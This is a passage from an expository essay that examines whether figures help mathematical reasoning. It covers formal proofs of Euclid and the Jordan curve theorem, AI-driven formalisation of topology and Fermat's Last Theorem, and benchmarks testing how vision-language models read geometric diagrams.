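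With the solver's help, the first proposition takes eight lines in LeanEuclid, compared with 44 steps in Coq. This comparison slightly favors LeanEuclid, because its version proves only that the sides are equal, not that the points form a proper triangle. Without that part, the Coq proof would have 23 steps. The shorter proof also relies on the solver's answers, which Lean cannot fully certify.

Murphy and colleagues also found a case missing from one of Euclid's figures. His 24th proposition states that if two sides of one triangle equal two sides of another, but the angles between those sides differ, the triangle with the larger angle has the longer third side. Euclid's proof copies one triangle onto the other, and the figure shows the copied corner on one side of a certain line. The corner can also fall on the other side, and the proof for that case is considerably harder.

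In January 2024, Murphy and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which received only text, and GPT-4V, which also received the figures. Each model saw five worked examples first. GPT-4 translated 18.9% of the theorem statements correctly and GPT-4V 21.0%. On proofs, which each model had to write in one attempt, GPT-4 scored 18.8% and GPT-4V 23.1%. The figures may have helped slightly. But the models failed about four times in five even though the solver supplied the picture-based steps, so those steps can't have been the main obstacle in the proofs. The researchers thought the repairs needed were often simple, such as putting the inputs to a step in the right order.

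Theorem statements are a less clear case. In LeanEuclid, they must include relations such as "between" and "same side", which Euclid almost never writes down, so a model may need to work out the figure before it can state the theorem. Murphy and colleagues, however, mostly blamed the wordiness of the language.

These scores come from models that are now long out of date. *MechGeo* (2026) works on harder problems, geometry questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and produced Lean statements and fully checked proofs for 44 of them. It uses geometric reasoning to break each proof into smaller goals, then translates some of these into polynomial equations and proves them by algebra. A program can check that algebra without a figure or a list of diagram facts.

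### An obvious theorem with a long proof

The Jordan curve theorem is the usual example of a claim that is easy to see in a picture but laborious to prove in text. It states that a closed loop in the plane that doesn't cross itself divides the rest of the plane into exactly two regions, an inside and an outside. In 2005, the mathematician Thomas Hales completed a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in the proof checker HOL Light. The same year, another team finished a proof of about 6,500 lines in another checker, Mizar. The two proofs build on different libraries of earlier theorems, so we can't tell from the line counts which is really shorter.

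For a loop made of finitely many straight pieces, the proof is short:

1. From any point that isn't on the loop, draw a ray in some fixed direction and count how often it crosses the loop. A corner counts only if the loop passes there from one side of the ray to the other.
2. As the point moves about without touching the loop, the count can change only by an even number. So no path that avoids the loop joins a point with an odd count to one with an even count.
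3. Two points close together on either side of an edge have counts of different kinds, so there are at least two regions.
4. From any point we can walk up to the loop and then along beside it, until we reach one of the two sides of a chosen edge. So there are at most two regions.

The theorem, however, covers every continuous loop. The edge of a Koch snowflake, for example, has smaller zigzags on every zigzag and no straight or smooth part. A ray can meet such a curve infinitely many times, and then the number of crossings is neither odd nor even. People who see an inside and an outside in a drawn loop are seeing the easy case. Much of the length of the formal proofs presumably comes from handling curves that nobody can draw accurately, and some comes from proving basic facts about the plane that the libraries lacked. The theorem is therefore a poor measure of the value of looking at a picture,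 since looking never established the whole theorem. Mathematicians are still writing about how best to prove parts of it, as in *Thomassen's proof and Filippov's proof of the Weak Jordan Theorem* (2026).

### Language models as formalisers

Formal proofs of this length used to take people months or years, but since late 2025 language models have been writing them in days or weeks. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, had a model work through a standard textbook by James Munkres, with a proof checker reporting its errors. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covers all the general topology in the same book, using a different proof checker.

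Zhang and colleagues worked on the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem in topology. It states that if a three-dimensional space is finite in extent, has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point, then the space is a three-dimensional sphere, up to bending and stretching. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003. For comparison, *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Anthropic's Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers.

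| Theorem or text | Subject | Lines of formal proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of Munkres (Urban) | general topology | about 130,000 | two weeks |
| All 39 general-topology sections of Munkres | general topology | 85,472 | 24 working days |
| Poincaré conjecture | topology and geometry | about 2.8 million | just over two weeks, after months of preparation |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | number theory | about 14 million | eleven days |

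Urban's two weeks cost about $100 in subscription fees, and the Poincaré project cost about $25,000.

The work on Munkres provides no evidence that pictures were the obstacle. In the Isabelle version, about 83% of the interaction ran without a person. People stepped in mostly to correct how the model worked, for example when it chose the easy goals first. But general topology is a weak test, because its theorems are about families of open sets and their proofs seldom depend on a drawing.

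The main result of *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025) has a geometric half and a combinatorial half, which is about choosing the best among many possible arrangements. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, formalised the combinatorial half in Lean in about a day, for an author who had never used Lean and didn't edit any of the code. The geometric half remained an ordinary written proof because the background theorems were not yet in Lean, so the lack of a formal version is little evidence about whether a model could follow the geometry.

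### What held up the Poincaré proof

The Poincaré project is the best available test because it concerns the shape of spaces and most of the libraries it needed were missing. Zhang and colleagues began in May 2026 and restarted in September with 90 intermediate statements. Mathematicians reviewed the statements while AI agents, mainly running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote the proofs, following a textbook by John Morgan and Gang Tian. The textbook mentions one classical result, that the spaces in question can be given a smooth structure, in an opening footnote. Proving it and its supporting theory took about 650,000 lines of Lean. However, the footnote relies on earlier mathematics rather than on a figure.

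Zhang and colleagues sort the hold-ups into gaps in the mathematics, problems with writing it in Lean, and coordination problems. They also list judgements that agents repeatedly found difficult, including whether two descriptions referred to the same geometric object. People often settle such questions by picturing the object, so this difficulty fits the hypothesis better than anything else in the project.

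Zhang and colleagues describe three places where mathematicians had to help. One was a decision about how general a result should be, and another was a missing argument about limits of curved spaces. The third was about families of curves. A step in the proof compares two loops using an annulus, a ring-shaped surface whose two edges are the loops. The formal statement had assumed only that both loops wind around an auxiliary circle the same number of times. That does not guarantee that such a ring exists, so the reviewers required the proof to supply one. A drawing encourages this sort of hidden assumption, because anyone who sketches the two loops will probably sketch the ring between them. But this is one case out of three, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the agents or the people who planned the proof introduced the assumption.

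Coordination problems also arose outside topology. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed partly because agents lost track of what the project had already done.

### Long proofs and hard proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem took five times as many lines as the Poincaré conjecture, although its proof contains little that anyone could draw. Formalisation lengthens algebraic proofs too, because they also leave out steps that an expert finds obvious. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes another project, by the company Math, Inc., on how tightly equal spheres can fill space of 8 and 24 dimensions. It turned 40 pages of research papers into 200,000 lines of Lean, or about 5,000 lines a page. The Isabelle version of Munkres, whose general-topology part has 241 pages, needed about 350 lines a page. The sphere problem is geometry, but nobody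 can picture 24 dimensions, and the proof is mostly analysis. How much a proof grows seems to depend at least as much on how condensed the original is, and on what the libraries already contain, as on whether it uses figures. To measure how much length comes from replacing pictures, somebody would have to formalise comparable proofs with and without figures in the same system. The 44 steps for Euclid's first proposition come closest to such a measurement, because we can see which of them replace the figure.

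A long proof is also not necessarily hard for a model to write. Claude averaged more than 50,000 lines an hour on the Fermat project. At that speed, it would have written 60,000 lines, the length of Hales's proof, in little more than an hour. If people use figures mainly to avoid long and tedious derivations, models now have less need of them.

These projects also started from proofs that people had already found. Perelman, Morgan and Tian had decided which surfaces to consider and where to cut them, perhaps with the help of pictures, before the agents began. Success at formalisation therefore shows that models can fill in what a picture leaves out, which is easier than reaching the conclusion in the first place. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the agents' proofs sometimes took a different route from the textbook. They plan to check these for useful new arguments, especially where an agent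 was stuck at first.

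## How well models read mathematical pictures

A formal proof doesn't use the figure and has to spell out the facts the figure shows. A vision-language model can take the figure as input, so in principle it could read those facts from it. Whether it does in practice depends on whether models misread the pictures people show them, which is the second claim in the hypothesis.

### How a picture reaches the language model

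Inside a language model, each word or fragment of a word becomes a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A vision-language model turns a picture into more vectors of the same kind, usually in four steps:

1. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into square patches. A common setting in earlier models was a picture 336 pixels wide and high with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
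2. Each patch becomes a vector, with some added numbers that record where the patch was.
3. The image encoder, usually a transformer itself, updates every vector using the others. The vector for one patch can then carry information about a long line that only passes through it.
4. A small network, the projector, converts the vectors to the length and format that the language model uses. The language model processes them together with the words of the question.

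Fine detail can disappear at any of these steps. If software shrinks a figure from 1,000 pixels wide to 336, a two-pixel gap between a line and a circle becomes less than one pixel, and the line looks tangent to the circle. Many encoders were trained to match photographs to captions, which rarely mention whether two lines meet, so the training did little to make them preserve this information. Even if the encoder keeps it, the projector may drop it or the language model may not use it.

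### Heptagons

Newer models accept larger pictures, so resizing matters less than it did. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Forgotten Polygons*, tested the later steps with shapes too large and simple for resizing to explain a mistake. They made 2,000 pictures of regular polygons with three to eight sides, with each polygon filling at least 15% of its picture, and asked 13 models to name the shape and count its sides.

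Almost every model recognised triangles and squares, but most named almost no heptagons. The abstract's claim that top models identify under 50% of regular polygons is true only of particular shapes. OpenAI's GPT-4o named 49% of the octagons, 92% of the heptagons and all the pentagons, averaging about 84% over the six shapes. But it counted the sides of only 58% of the heptagons correctly, so it can't usually have recognised them by counting.

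The language model inside every system answered correctly when asked in words how many sides a heptagon has. Rudman and colleagues therefore looked at the vectors the encoders produced. In one model, an average of 99.1% of the 20 pictures with vectors closest to a triangle's were also triangles. For a heptagon, only 41.1% were also heptagons, and most of the others were hexagons and octagons. They also found that models confuse the shapes that books mention least.

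In a second experiment, the sides of the heptagon were labeled with letters in random order, and the model was told to use the letters when counting. GPT-4o's score rose from 7% to 93%. On an unfamiliar 15-sided shape, an arrow on top of a plus sign, it rose from 3% to 96%. Without letters, the model scored 1% on this shape even when it reasoned step by step. The letters probably helped because models are good at reading text in pictures and could list the letters instead of following the outline.

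### Lengths, angles and triangles

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VisOnlyQA*, wrote 1,600 questions that need hardly any reasoning or knowledge, only an accurate look at a figure. The 12 tasks cover geometry, charts, chemical structures and solid objects. They tested 23 models and gave samples of the questions to people. These are the scores, in per cent, on the six geometry tasks that use figures from existing datasets:

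| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 50 | 58 | 66 | 96.7 |
| Quadrilateral | 50 | 48 | 52 | 90.0 |
| Diameter | 20 | 27 | 55 | 93.3 |
| Length | 20 | 34 | 59 | 93.3 |
| Angle | 20 | 38 | 56 | 86.7 |
| Area | 50 | 69 | 90 | 100 |

Over all ten tasks on existing figures, GPT-4o averaged 48.8% and people averaged 93.5%. Kamoi and colleagues report an average of 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their scores for the individual tasks average about 70%. They also say the model performs close to chance on most tasks with geometric shapes, but their table supports this only for quadrilaterals and, less clearly, for triangles.

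Those two tasks matter most for the hypothesis. In the triangle task, a model has to say whether a statement such as "There is a triangle ABC in this figure" is true. The answer depends on which points the lines join, so it is a co-exact fact, the kind that Euclid takes from a figure. A model that can't tell whether a triangle is there misses the most useful information in the figure, whereas bad estimates of length may matter little in a proof, because nobody should rely on a figure for an exact length.

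Kamoi and colleagues also tried to find where models lose visual detail. They compared pairs of models that share an image encoder but have language models of different sizes. After extra training on the same tasks, Qwen2-VL scored 54.6% on computer-generated figures with the smaller language model and 65.0% with the larger one. The questions require little reasoning, so the larger language model apparently extracts more information from the same image vectors. The encoder therefore can't be the only weak point, although Rudman and colleagues call it the main one.

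The newest models in these tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Models have since become much better at general tests of reading pictures. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64% on a broad set of academic questions with images. Vals AI has stopped running the test because scores no longer separate the best models. But Kamoi and colleagues point out that its predecessor, MMMU, mixes perception with knowledge and reasoning, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model reads every line in a picture correctly.

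### Reasoning around the picture

A model may answer correctly without having read the figure. In *Math Blind*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested how well models read diagrams separately from how well they reason about them. The models did poorly at classifying shapes, counting objects and identifying relationships between objects, and they scored near zero at marking an object's exact location. Sun and colleagues call the result "blind faith in text" because the models relied on cues in a problem's wording instead of the diagram.

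Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Their benchmark has more than 13,000 questions about handwriting, emoji, mathematics, physics and chemistry, at three levels: recognising symbols, reasoning about them, and spotting or correcting errors. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had five people answer a sample of 1,000 questions. People did best at recognition and worse as the reasoning got harder, but many models did worse at recognition than at the harder levels.

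In mathematics, the models often misjudged what type of function a graph showed or what a geometric figure looked like, but they sometimes did better on questions about the properties of the same sorts of graph. The reason can't be determined from the scores, because the levels use different questions. Li and colleagues' worked examples are more informative. A model might misread a curve and still give a plausible explanation by recalling what logarithmic or quadratic functions usually do.

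This confirms that models misread pictures, but also that misreading need not stop them from getting the answer. A solver who knows enough about logarithms may not need to see the curve. Relying on that knowledge fails when the figure isn't typical, which is when a person would most want to look at it.

Models also often read a picture correctly and still answer wrongly. In the *Seeing vs. Counting* experiments, most wrong answers came with an exact transcription of the drawing. *VRIQ* (2026) tested 21 models, including three of the strongest of 2026, on non-mathematical visual puzzles. In the part of the test designed to diagnose errors, even the strongest models gave wrong answers to about 9–12% of the questions although a judge had rated their descriptions of the pictures correct. As models get better at reading pictures, a larger share of their mistakes may be of this kind.

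### Connection, enclosure and knots

The benchmarks above barely test topology. *MindTopo* (2026) has 3,900 questions and puzzles about five properties that bending and stretching preserve: whether a path is unbroken, whether things are separate, what order they come in, whether a boundary encloses something, and whether a rope is knotted. Even the strongest of the thirteen models tested did worse than people on the easier of its two levels.

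Each property has a reasoning task and a planning task. For enclosure, a model might have to determine whether some sheep are inside a fence, and then trap a moving animal in a simulated game. For knots, it has to determine whether a rope is truly knotted, and then untangle ropes without passing one through another. Every model did better at reasoning than at planning. According to Microsoft's *MindTopo reveals VLMs’ spatial reasoning abilities*, models usually made mistakes about still pictures because they misread them, for example by missing a wall or crossing. Planning mistakes came later, when a model had read the scene correctly but failed to track it over several moves.

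A model that misreads one crossing can get the knot wrong. If we switch one crossing in the usual drawing of a trefoil, so that the gap moves to the other strand, the rope is no longer knotted and we can pull it out into a plain loop. The only visible change is the position of a gap a few pixels wide, so a model that goes by the familiar outline will wrongly call it a trefoil.

The planning result may matter more for the hypothesis, because diagrammatic reasoning often means mentally altering a picture. But these are puzzles with simulated objects, and solving them also takes planning over many turns, which isn't specific to topology. A model could lose track of a long game for the same reason that agents in the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of their own project.

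### Proofs without words

Following an argument through a figure is harder than naming what is in it. A proof without words is a diagram, with little or no text, from which a reader can work out why a theorem is true. According to Nelsen's *Proofs Without Words*, such diagrams began to appear in *Mathematics Magazine* about 1975. Rufus Isaacs, an early contributor, wrote of the pleasure of "grasping a mathematical truth from visual evidence alone", a remark reprinted by the Mathematical Association of America.

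*PWW-Bench*, a benchmark from 2026, tests vision-language models on 403 of these diagrams, each on a single page. For each one, a model has to identify the theorem, point to the parts of the figure that make the argument work, and reconstruct the chain of reasoning.

Draw 25 dots in a five-by-five square. Separate off the dot in one corner, then the L-shaped band of three dots around it, then the next band, and so on. Here each dot is replaced by the number of its band:

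```
1 2 3 4 5
2 2 3 4 5
3 3 3 4 5
4 4 4 4 5
5 5 5 5 5
```

The theorem is that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and in this case 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25. The lines between the dots determine which theorem the figure proves. If they ran diagonally, the same dots would fall into groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the figure would prove that adding the numbers from 1 up to n and back down to 1 also gives n². A model that counts every dot correctly but misses the lines might therefore choose the wrong theorem, or say only that the figure is about square numbers, which is too vague.

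The parts that carry the argument are the bands and the corner dot of each. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Band k has k dots along each arm, and both arms include the corner dot, so it has k + k − 1 = 2k − 1 dots. As k goes from 1 to n, this gives the first n odd numbers.
2. Every dot is in exactly one band, so the bands together contain all n² dots.
3. Nothing here depends on the number five. Another band around a square of side n always makes a square of side n + 1.

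The figure can't show the last step, because any drawing has a particular size. Giaquinto raised this problem of over-generalising, and a reader has to notice that it causes no error here.

Other proofs without words require the reader to imagine movement. ThatsMaths' *Proofs without Words* (2023) describes one for Pythagoras's theorem. Four copies of a right triangle with legs a > b and hypotenuse c fit inside a square of side c, leaving a square hole in the middle. The hole has side a − b because the long leg of each triangle runs past the short leg of the next. The triangles have a total area of 2ab, so c² = (a − b)² + 2ab = a² + b². In the ThatsMaths version, the coloured triangles slide from one arrangement to another. The reader has to match each triangle with its copy in the next panel and see that nothing overlaps, which is close to what was hardest for models in *MindTopo*.

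*PWW-Bench* reports a pilot test of eight models, some leading commercial systems and some with publicly available weights, on a balanced subset of its diagrams. A language model graded the answers against detailed marking schemes that people had checked. All eight models showed serious failures of visual understanding, and they did not reconstruct the correct proof even when given the theorem.

That last finding is the most telling because it rules out a simple failure to recognise the theorem, which telling the model the theorem should fix. It also separates reading the figure from knowing the mathematics. Anyone told that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can prove it in a line without the figure. Writing the sum forwards and then backwards underneath gives n columns that each add up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n². Current models can certainly write this proof, so if they fail the task,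 it is presumably because their argument isn't the one in the figure, or because they match the right argument to the wrong parts.

This makes *PWW-Bench* the closest of these benchmarks to the skill in the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that models are worse at reaching the theorems. Grading also matters more than it does for counting sides, because a figure may support more than one argument and a marking scheme may expect only one of them. Almost any adult can count the sides of a heptagon, but some of these diagrams take even a mathematician a while, so the size of the gap between models and people depends on how well people do under the same scheme.

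An essay from the MAA argues that a proof without words is only a set of marks that can express a proof. On this view, *PWW-Bench* requires models to supply most of the argument themselves, and they may sometimes fail because they can't explain the proof, not because they misread the picture.

### Training on figures

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that a lack of training figures with accurate descriptions is only part of the reason models read figures badly. They trained several small models on 10,000 examples of each of seven tasks. The models became almost perfect at comparing the sizes of solid objects, and all but the smallest improved a lot on lengths and areas. The models improved much less on triangles and quadrilaterals, even in figures made by the same program as the training examples, and hardly at all on the angles between solid objects. A model with 26 billion parameters ended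 up no better than one with 8 billion.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Geometric Perception in VLMs via Translator-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the training method was also at fault. Their program generates a figure from a short piece of code that lists its points, lines, circles and constraints, such as right angles. These can be listed in any order, but the obvious training method, teaching a model to write the code from the figure, penalises every order except the one in the example.

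The model writes ten descriptions of each figure in ordinary sentences. A second model turns each description into code, and software scores how closely the code matches the original. Training then makes the high-scoring descriptions more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The table gives scores before and after training, on a scale of 0 to 100, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

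| Model | Generated figures | 100 figures collected by people | 203 geometry questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58.0 → 66.2 | 58.1 → 60.3 | 30.0 → 40.4 |
| InternVL3 | 58.4 → 67.4 | 58.7 → 60.9 | 29.1 → 40.4 |
| LLaVA-Next | 41.0 → 51.9 | 42.5 → 45.9 | 26.1 → 33.5 |

Yu and colleagues' abstract reports a relative gain of 26.5% on generated figures, from 41.0 to 51.9. On figures that people had collected, the models gained only 2 to 3.5 points. Yet they improved by more than seven points at answering questions, which is odd given how little they improved at reading unfamiliar figures. The figures in the questions may resemble the generated ones, or the training may have changed something besides perception. The scores also understate how well the models read circles, because the translator reproduced circles with only about 75% accuracy, even from descriptions written with the correct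 code in view.

Sun and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, training models to represent a diagram as a network of shapes and the relations between them. The models' score for locating objects rose by 79%, but their scores on four public reasoning tests rose by only 3–4%.

Special training helps small models, but mostly on figures like those in the training set. Comparisons of successive commercial models give stronger evidence that the weakness comes from a lack of training. On Kamoi and colleagues' length questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 40% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a year later, scored 59%. Scores on triangles rose from 47% to 66%, but scores on quadrilaterals went from 53% to 52%, which is no better than guessing. The improvement on most tasks makes a permanent barrier unlikely, but it is unclear how much of the remaining gap more training will close.

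### When the problem comes in words

All of these tests use pictures, and a failure to read pictures is poor evidence about what a solver can work out from a description. Burnham's puzzle was posed in words, so an image encoder that confuses heptagons with octagons could not have caused the miscount. Giroux, who is blind, could not read any of the printed figures in *VisOnlyQA*, but he is a professional geometer.

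Success at reading pictures is also poor evidence of how well a model does geometry in words. In a weakly multimodal model, training on images doesn't change how the model handles text, so it could learn to read every figure perfectly without getting better at geometry in words.

Misreading would matter for a problem stated in words if the model drew its own figure and took facts from it. The false proof that every triangle is isosceles relies on a misplaced point in the sketch. A model that drew the point correctly but misread which side of C it was on would make the same mistake.

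## The same problem in words, as a picture, and both

To test the hypothesis, we need scores for the same model on both pictures and words. Comparing problems that come with figures to other problems that don't isn't enough, because the two groups may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the figures. In *MathNet* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 85.1% of the problems with figures and 76.7% of those without. In *M3Kang* (2026), every model that beat guessing did better on the problems without figures, although people found the ones with figures easier. These results seem to conflict. In *Compose and Fuse* (2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues attribute conflicting reports of this kind partly to a lack of controlled tests.

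A matched-format test gives a model the same problem in words, as a picture, or both, grades each version the same way, and compares the scores. In an early example, *MathVerse* (2024), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues wrote six versions of each problem, some with most of the information in the text and others with most of it in the diagram.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Picture beats words | The model reads the figure well but has trouble working out the same facts from text, as the hypothesis predicts |
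| Words and picture together beat words | The picture supplies something the model doesn't get from the words, as the hypothesis predicts |
| Words and picture together equal words | The model ignores the picture, or it can already get everything it needs from the words |
| Words beat picture | The model reads the picture badly, or the words state facts that someone looking at the picture has to find |

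Researchers match the versions in different ways, and this affects what the scores mean:

- They may delete the figure and leave the wording alone, which shows whether the model needs the figure.
- They may describe the figure in words, or generate words and figure from the same data. This is the closest to a test of the hypothesis.
- They may turn the wording itself into an image. The picture then shows sentences and formulas, so the test is about reading text from an image and not about diagrams.

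### Questions about the positions of points

*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 short questions of 25 types, such as whether three points lie on a line or where the midpoint of a segment is. A solver can answer them from the positions of the points, with no auxiliary construction. Each question has three formats. The first gives the coordinates in words. The second shows labelled points on a grid, and the text explains how to join them. The third shows the full figure with its lines drawn, and the text contains only the question.

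One question gives the points A = (2, 1), B = (3, 0), C = (−8, −1) and D = (9, 0), and the solver has to find where the lines AB and CD meet. The first line is x + y = 3 and the second is x − 17y = 9. Subtracting gives 18y = −6, so the lines meet at (10/3, −1/3). The version with a picture has the same question but no coordinates.

The team tested more than 45 models, which had to answer without writing any steps. A number counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the right value. In the example, a model could pass by just giving point B, (3, 0). The table gives the average score across models, in per cent.

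| Category | Coordinates in words | Points only | Full figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing areas | 55.1 | 33.6 | 50.6 |
| Basic coordinate tasks (midpoints, areas, points on a line) | 32.4 | 19.2 | 53.4 |
| Is this segment a diameter? | 59.4 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Intersections and lengths | 26.1 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
| Reflections and rotations | 12.1 | 27.9 | 18.6 |
| Parallel and perpendicular lines | 51.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
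| Special lines of a triangle | 32.8 | 57.3 | 42.8 |
| Triangles and circles | 35.2 | 47.6 | 39.4 |
| Symmetry | 65.4 | 50.0 | 68.9 |

Scores were higher with full figures than with words in seven of the nine categories, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the first column comes from language models that received only text, and the other two come from vision-language models, so the comparison uses the same problems but different models. Scores also varied widely from model to model. On the basic coordinate tasks, the standard deviation was about 40 points for both words and full figures. The questions about parallel and perpendicular lines are all yes-or-no, so scores near 50% in every format mean that the models were mostly guessing.

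Comparing the two picture formats is safer, because the same models saw both. With only the points, Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when judging whether three points were on one line (51%) or whether a segment was a diameter (52%). With the lines drawn, it scored 100% on both. This looks like a free ride, because once the points are joined, three points on a line make a single straight line instead of a triangle, and a diameter visibly passes through the centre. The model scored 0% on reflections and rotations in both formats. Its score on midpoints, areas and perimeters rose from 3.4% to 79.0% with the lines drawn, which is harder to explain, because drawing the sides of a parallelogram doesn't display its area.

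People who saw only the points got about 74.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 65% for the best model. But people got none of the questions about intersections and lengths right, and only 5% of those about reflections and rotations. These questions are easy to state and may take one line of algebra, but few people can answer them at a glance.

Abdullaeva and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of a standard image encoder, without changing the encoder. The classifier answered 92.6% of the questions correctly across eight yes-or-no tasks with full figures. The encoder's output therefore kept most of the information needed, and models that fail such questions may be losing it after the encoding step.

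*NoReGeo* bans written steps, so it is a good test of whether a model gets an answer immediately, as a person does by looking. But its results are weak evidence of how hard the conclusion is to reach, because a model allowed to write two equations can solve the example without any intuition. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from 2025.

### Taking the figure away

For *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) took 661 university-level problems with figures from a company's private documents, so that no model could have seen them in training. They classed 603 of the problems as graduate-level, and about four-fifths are in calculus. Five graduate students redrew the figures by hand, and the team also printed and photographed the originals.

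| Model | Original figure | Hand-drawn | Photographed | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4 | 41.5 | 40.9 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 38.7 | 40.9 | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL | 40.9 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 50.5 |

Qwen3-VL scored almost ten points higher without the figures. Wang and colleagues conclude that images contribute less as problems get harder, and that models treat them as noise. On 82% of the problems, GPT-5 was either right on all three versions of the figure or wrong on all three, which they take as a sign that models don't really use the figures. But a model that read every version perfectly would be just as consistent as one that ignored them, so the scores without figures are needed to distinguish the two.

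The comparison also doesn't support the claim about difficulty. The scores with and without figures are averages over all 661 problems, nearly all of them graduate-level, so they can't show a trend from easier to harder problems. The effect may depend more on the subject than on difficulty. When a calculus problem gives a function as a formula, the function's graph adds nothing that a solver needs.

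Some of the other scores are hard to believe. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 61.7% without figures, well above GPT-5's score with figures. The language model it was built on scored 24.7% on the same text. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on images taught the larger Qwen3-VL something that also helps with text. Singh and colleagues compared similar pairs of models and found almost no such benefit, so a difference in how *MathSight* ran or graded the conditions may be a better explanation.

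Removing the figure had the opposite effect on middle-school problems. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan began with 541 problems from an American curriculum and kept the 376 whose figures contain information missing from the text. Six models tried each problem three times with the figure and three times without. In each condition, a problem counted as solved if the model got it right in at least two of the three attempts.

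With the figures, the models solved between 34.0% (Grok 2) and 57.7% (o4-mini) of the problems. Without them, the models declined to answer in 95–99% of attempts and were right in less than 3%. In one problem, a wire is bent around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle, and the task is to find its length. The figure shows the wire forming a row of semicircular bumps, and the correct answer is 62.8. Without the figure, o3 added up the sides of the rectangle in one attempt and answered 36, and Grok 4 replied that it needed a description of the wire's path.

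So models do use figures when a problem depends on them, but this follows almost entirely from how Croteau and Heffernan chose the problems. A person without the figure would also have to guess at the bumps. The experiment shows that models get information from figures, but does not show that they reason with them.

Choosing problems that needed their figures was difficult. One person labelled all 541 by whether the figure was necessary, and a second person checked 153 of them and agreed on 88% of those. When a model got a problem right without its figure, Croteau and Heffernan reread the text. In six cases the text was enough. One of these problems gave a boy's starting savings and how much he added each week, and the graph showed somebody else's savings. In fourteen other cases, the solver had to assume something, such as that a point was halfway along a number line, and Croteau and Heffernan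 kept those problems.

They also examined 83 problems that either the reasoning models (which work through long chains of thought before answering) or the other models could solve, but not both. Only reasoning models solved 68 of these. Raters found misreadings of the figure in 58 of the 68 failed answers they checked and in 15 of the 68 correct ones.

### Adding a picture to complete text

A more direct test takes problems that can be stated fully in text and presents the same information as text, as an image, and as both. According to Singh and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* The Qwen3 models they tested did best on text alone, so adding an image with the same information lowered their scores, although a person can usually ignore a redundant figure.

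*Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (Ando and Mineshima, 2026) studied syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about three sets. The model had to decide whether the conclusion followed from the premises, contradicted them, or did neither. Every version stated the premises in ordinary sentences, and three versions added a formula, a diagram typed as rows of dashes, or an image of an Euler diagram to each premise.

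| Percentage correct on 285 problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 84.6 | 68.8 |
| With formulas | 84.6 | 71.2 |
| With typed diagrams | 81.1 | 64.9 |
| With Euler diagrams | 84.2 | 67.0 |

Euler diagrams help people with these problems, and they should be especially useful against the common mistake of reversing a statement. Someone who reads "all dogs are animals" as "all animals are dogs", and then learns that no dogs are cats, may conclude that no cats are animals. An Euler diagram puts the dogs inside the animals, so it is easy to see that the reverse doesn't follow. But the models did slightly worse with the diagrams on problems designed to catch this mistake. Claude's score fell from 84.2% to 73.7% and GPT-4o-mini's from 52.6% to 36.8%. The percentages imply that there were only 19 such problems, so Claude missed two more with the diagrams and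 GPT-4o-mini missed three more.

The experiment also left out the main benefit of an Euler diagram. Ando and Mineshima drew a separate diagram for each premise, one with the dogs inside the animals and another with the dogs apart from the cats. Neither shows how cats relate to animals. A conclusion can be a free ride only if both premises are drawn in the same diagram, and here the model had to combine them itself. Each picture only repeated what its sentence had already stated, so we would expect small differences.

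Both models date from 2024 and had to reply with just a label. An earlier study from the same group, using other models, found that Euler diagrams can help. Ando and Mineshima think the choice of model may explain the difference.

### Why words might win

A model may do better with words than with a picture because it can't use the picture well, or because the words already contain what the picture shows. Showing the text as an image rules out the second explanation, since both versions then contain the same sentences.

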